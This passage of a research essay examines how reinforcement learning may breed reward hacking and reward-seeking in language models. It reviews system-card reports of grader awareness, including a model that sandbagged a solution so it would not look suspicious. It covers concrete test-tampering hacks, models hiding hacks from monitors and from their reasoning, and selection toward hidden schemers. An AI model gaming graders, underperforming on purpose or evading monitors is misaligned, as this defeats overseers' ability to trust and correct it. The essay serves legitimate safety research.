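The essay's simulations follow a similar scaling law. Under these assumptions, a habit too rare to survive in any single environment could still become dominant in a large collection of environments.

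The calculation assumes that S starts above L everywhere. The essay's model also trains on all environments at once. The essay reports that the conclusions looked much the same with sequences of increasing difficulty, but it gives no results for them, so the model provides little evidence about curricula.

### Grader awareness in system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, contain some evidence on whether attending to graders helps models earn reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used linear probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity, on Claude Fable 5. The model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This distinction grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader,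 the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

The fall in reward suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward, as the toy model requires. It doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because knowing what a grader checks can also help a model that is trying to do what the user asked. Interfering with a network's internal activity can also lower performance for unrelated reasons.

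Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers the same models. A summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026) gives figures for coding environments with a high risk of hacking. The model was aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes, almost always without writing it down, and in 6% it was trying to exploit this. In real use, the rate of awareness was about 3%. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding caveats, rather than the code itself.

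Those environments were selected for their risk, so 24% is not an average over all training. Højmark and colleagues cite a rate of about 5% of sampled training episodes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that rate by monitoring the model's internal activity. The two figures come from different models and different selections of episodes, so they don't establish a trend.

Thinking about graders can also lead a model to conceal what it has done. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on unwritten grader awareness in training. Højmark and colleagues recount that the card also describes a case in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

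OpenAI's reports concentrate on what models write, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming in the chain of thought. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, reports that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so the true increase may be larger. Apollo Research, an independent organization that tested Astra before its release, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

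These figures show that awareness of tests is common in a recent frontier model, but not where it came from. Astra and Sol differ in much more than the variety of their training tasks, and a model may learn to recognize tests from its pretraining text as well as from reinforcement learning.

### A comparison that would isolate variety

None of these studies compared copies of the same model trained on narrower and broader sets of tasks. *Physics of RL* outlines such an experiment. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward improves a language model's success rate, and measure by how much. They would then finetune the model so that it reasons this way often enough for a small training run to reinforce the behavior. They would then train copies with reinforcement learning, some on a single environment and others on larger sets. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking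 should be able to start out rarer and still take over in the copies trained on larger sets.

To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would need to give every copy the same total number of training attempts. Otherwise the copies with more environments would also get more training, which the o3 results suggest may increase reward-seeking by itself. The sets of environments would also have to match in difficulty and in the share of faulty graders. A large set is more likely to contain one environment that strongly rewards thinking about the grader, so researchers would need to train on each environment separately and compare the large set with both the best and the average of these runs. They would also need several runs of each kind, because small early differences can decide which strategy a run settles on, as Geodesic's simulations illustrate.

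Training can vary in its kinds of task or its kinds of grader. One copy of a model could train on 16 kinds of task that all use the same grading method, while another trains on one kind of task under 16 grading methods. If models become interested in reward because narrow habits stop working when graders change, the second copy should become more reward-seeking than the first.

Testing for a curriculum effect would require another set of runs on identical tasks, either shuffled or ordered so that tasks with unstated requirements come first, then those with hidden tests, then those with unknown grading criteria, and finally those with faulty graders. Researchers could also leave out the middle groups, much as Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding some of the simpler functions in their digital organisms. If the model became a reward-seeker only when the middle groups were included, that would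 show that they help lead it from the first group to reward-seeking.

The contrastive method could then measure reward-seeking in environments where none of the copies had practiced. To find out why a model wants reward, researchers might add documents saying that scores no longer affect training or deployment. A model that wants reward for its own sake should still follow the grader. One that wants reward as a means to something else should stop, provided it believes the documents and isn't pursuing reward out of habit.

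## Removing unintended steps toward gaming

If ordinary training can accidentally create steps toward gaming, developers can try to remove them. They can fix graders that reward exploits, filter the demonstrations, drop or reschedule tasks, and reword the prompt, which is a language model's starting point. Most of the experiments measure reward hacking, because hacks are easier to measure than motives.

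### Repairing graders

In the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, a model can cheat only because it can edit the files that contain the problem and the test. Khalifa and colleagues recommend putting the test where the model can't change it and checking files for tampering. *Shallow Beliefs* describes an experiment that trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and several loopholes. By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt, and they became more misaligned in unrelated tests. The paper found no such increase in misalignment in models trained with the loopholes closed.

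However, developers can repair only the flaws they find, and Rajan's audit suggests they miss many. Repairs also remove the reward for only one step on the ladder from ordinary tasks to training gaming, which is siding with a faulty grader against the user. Sound graders still reward the earlier steps, such as predicting hidden tests.

### Cleaning the demonstrations

In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack when its demonstrations included only solutions with correct arithmetic, rather than every solution that passed the test. Khalifa and colleagues compared this filter with changes made during reinforcement learning, which they tested on a copy of the model that had imitated the unfiltered solutions.

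| Change | Hacking | Problems actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks removed from the demonstrations | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild ban in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict ban in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting (permission to hack, during training only) | Below 20% | Fell at first, then partly recovered |

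The strict ban stopped the hacking, but the model also stopped solving problems. Measuring only hacking would have made all five changes look similar.

Filtering requires a reliable check of correctness only once, before training begins, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. Detection was easy here because every hack changes a file. Increasing the penalty also reduced hacking outside the game, with the model's cheating rate falling from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

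Clean demonstrations can't help a model that discovers a hack by itself, as two of the eight models in the original experiment did. A filter that misses most hacks may not help much either. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of programming agents, half of which contained hacks. When they removed only the hacks they had labeled, a fifth of the total, about 44% of the remaining recordings still contained hacks, and the model hacked more than it did under nearly every other method. Removing all the hacks worked much better and kept the imitation stage from adding a hacking habit. But it did not remove what the model already knew, so when the prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the model still hacked in about 30% of tasks, the same as before training.

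### Changing the tasks and their order

Developers could instead leave out tasks with exploitable graders. Ward and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, training it on ordinary coding problems without loopholes and testing it on the arithmetic game. The model did not learn to hack, but it improved only slightly at the game. The exploitable tasks were also the ones that taught the skill, so leaving them out limits what the model learns unless sound tasks can teach the same skill.

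Deng and colleagues found that reordering tasks delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Prime Intellect found that a hack spreads faster when the intended task is too hard, which suggests waiting to introduce a task until the model can sometimes solve it honestly. A fixed easy-to-hard schedule doesn't ensure this, because it introduces harder tasks even if the model can't solve them yet. Neither experiment tested whether a different task order would keep a model that hacks from developing a general interest in reward.

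### Giving permission to exploit

Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit and its reward in place but changes what the model learns from using it. In the training prompt, developers tell the model that it may exploit the grader in this run, or even that it should, and they remove that text before using the model. A model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so rewarding the hack doesn't necessarily teach it to disobey or to think of itself as a cheater.

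This could help in two ways. The model might hack less once the permission is gone, as Khalifa and colleagues observed in their game, or it might keep hacking without becoming misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* tested the second possibility with a prompt that called reward hacking aligned behavior "in this case". The models learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

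Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the inoculation prompt in their open models, but hacking had not consistently made those models misaligned, so the prompt may have had less to prevent. In Ward and colleagues' main experiment with the arithmetic game, inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

Permitting hacks can also make them more frequent during training, so training reinforces more of them. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen warns that inoculation might also make a schemer's strategy more familiar to the model. Inoculation lets a model exploit a grader while keeping its intention to follow instructions, and a schemer similarly does what training rewards while protecting its goals from change. Mallen still considers the method promising, and suggests mixing in a smaller amount of training without permission to hack, on tasks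 where developers trust the grading.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model a relatively harmless reason for seeking high scores, so that training strengthens this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Ideally, they could easily satisfy the motive when the model is in use, for example by assigning a high score in advance. The proposal could backfire, because a model that has learned to think about scores may look for hacks more often.

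### Preparing the model in advance

Inoculation works only in training runs whose prompts the developer controls. *Shallow Beliefs* therefore tested whether synthetic documents could protect a model beforehand. The documents described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. Afterward, the model spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged.

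The documents did not protect the model. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents had average misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing them. They also learned to hack faster, because the documents had taught them about the exploits. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, the model already associated hacking with bad behavior, and the documents probably strengthened that association instead of replacing it. In a control experiment, the documents linked hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not already associated with it, and models trained on them did adopt those views after learning to hack. A model's stated views on hacking are therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

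Training a model in good character has a similar weakness. *It's Just a Small Weapon* taught GPT-OSS 20B a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, through documents, imitation and reinforcement learning with a judge. It then trained the model in coding environments with exploitable graders. On one set of coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, the original GPT-OSS went from hacking 3% of the time to 38%, and the character-trained versions also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the rules into about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the hacking. Those questions were single conversations, and the lesson did not carry over to programming tasks with many steps.

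On short writing tasks with exploitable scoring rules, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model after both had the same reinforcement learning. Good character may therefore limit how far hacking spreads even if it doesn't prevent hacking where training rewards it. But on one of the two sets of coding tasks, monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to detect.

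In a parallel experiment, training rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as math problems. The character-trained models still remembered their rules but learned to argue around them. They reasoned that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used one small model and deliberately made every coding environment exploitable, so ordinary training would put less pressure on a model's character.

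### How a penalty can move a behavior

A penalty works only if it makes the unwanted behavior less rewarding than the alternatives, and in group-relative training even a large penalty may fail to do this. In Countdown-Code, leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, an honest success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a detected hack earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty. With p = 0.75, a hack earns 0.25. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight fail, the hack still scores above average, so training reinforces it. In versions of the algorithm that divide by the standard deviation of the scores, the hack gets the same advantage that an honest success would have had in its place. Training discourages the hack only if at least two of the other seven attempts succeed honestly. With p = 0.25, at least six must succeed, which may be why larger penalties worked better.

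Penalties can also push a model toward exploits that the detector misses. When Ward and colleagues began reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B replaced the test in 2.0% of its attempts with one that accepts anything. In another 1.6%, it removed the check on how often a number may be used. Without a penalty, the model came to use the first hack in most attempts. The researchers then added a penalty based on a monitor that recognized only the first hack. The model stopped using that hack entirely, so a developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that it no longer hacked, but it used the second hack in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

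The second hack was already about as common as the first, and the penalty removed the first, its main alternative, while leaving the second's reward unchanged. The second hack could therefore have spread without a hidden motive.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar problem with a model's written reasoning. Google used a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on the reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

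If those features track the number of hacks, hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline in mentions.

Reasoning can become less informative even without such pressure. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output. This stage didn't require a monitor, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor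 again in a model that had learned to hide its behavior from one.

### Routing what the model learns from a hack

Gradient routing uses an imperfect monitor without making reward depend on it. Ward and colleagues' version, GRAFT, adds two small sets of parameters to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. One set is meant to hold useful skills and the other to hold hacking.

1. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on, and a monitor flags some of the hacks.
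2. Flagged attempts change only the parameters meant for hacking, while all other attempts change both sets.
3. The model also practices with only the useful set switched on, preferably on tasks that can't be hacked.
4. After training, the developers delete the set meant for hacking.

Hacks still earn full reward whether or not the monitor catches them, so the model gets no extra reward by switching to hacks that the monitor misses.

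In the arithmetic game, the monitor again detected only one hack, replacing the tests. With both sets switched on, the trained model used this hack in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it almost never used any hack, and it succeeded about 16 percentage points more often than before training on a version of the game without loopholes. When the researchers deleted one set without having routed the updates, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts.

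Hacks that the monitor misses could train cheating into the useful set of parameters, because unflagged attempts change both sets. In this experiment, unflagged hacks never became common. The model was already earning reward from the flagged hack, so another would have added little. In some smaller experiments, the model used both kinds of hack throughout training, yet the deletion still reduced both. Ward and colleagues suggest that the parameters meant for hacking may absorb much of the learning from unflagged hacks, but their evidence for this is weak.

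GRAFT also worked when Qwen3-32B learned to imitate recordings of programming agents. Only a fifth of the hacks were labeled, but the trained model did not hack in any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt asked it to. When the prompt did not ask for hacking, GRAFT had no clear advantage over several simpler methods. The experiment had one training run per method.

Routing often reduces performance somewhat. Useful skills can end up in the parameters that developers delete, and if the full model learns to hack every time, it has no honest attempts to learn from. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and monitors with simple blind spots. Ward and colleagues did not test language-model monitors, whose errors are less predictable.

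### Selecting for hidden motives

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) discusses a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training could explain such a decline, but so could a shift toward cheating that is harder to detect.

Mallen argues that motives could shift in a similar way. If developers repeatedly train away or discard models that visibly seek reward, the remaining models may be those that care about passing inspection. Some could be schemers or want lasting influence over the AI's behavior. Redwood Research calls this a pressure toward longer-term and more ambitious motives.

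The danger of this pressure depends on how many good models the developers have to choose from. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of models that openly seek reward and 10% of those that hide it, and never rejects a good model. The table shows how two such inspections would change two hypothetical groups of 100 models.

| | Good | Openly reward-seeking | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
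| Mostly good, at first | 79 | 20 | 1 | 1% |
| After two inspections | 79 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1% |
| None good, at first | 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| After two inspections | 0 | 1 | 4 | 81% |

In the first group, inspection removes nearly all the open reward-seekers but barely changes the risk of choosing a hidden one. In the second, it mostly selects for models that hide their reward-seeking. Mallen's concern therefore applies most strongly if training nearly always produces reward-seekers and developers keep trying until a model passes inspection.

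Training against a behavior also changes the model, though the argument about this effect is less certain. Training can strengthen a hidden long-term motive only if that motive already influences some attempts. A reward-seeker can adapt more easily in other ways, such as by ceasing to mention hacks or to believe that a test is honest. The displaced hacks in the arithmetic game and the unmentioned ones in Google's run fit these simpler explanations, so they are weak evidence that penalties create schemers.

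A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* also objects that training episodes are currently short, so covert power-seeking has little time to bring any benefit before the reward arrives. Longer tasks would weaken this objection. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may also fade if the model never uses it in training, although frequent inspections could give the model a reason to use it to work out how to appear trustworthy.

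An advantage of open reward-seeking is that developers can notice it and use it as evidence that their training needs to change. To preserve that evidence, they can keep some of the best checks out of training and use them only for measurement. Redwood Research points out that competition will make this hard to sustain. If training keeps producing misaligned models, sound checks will keep detecting them, and a developer in a race may prefer to train against the warning signs.
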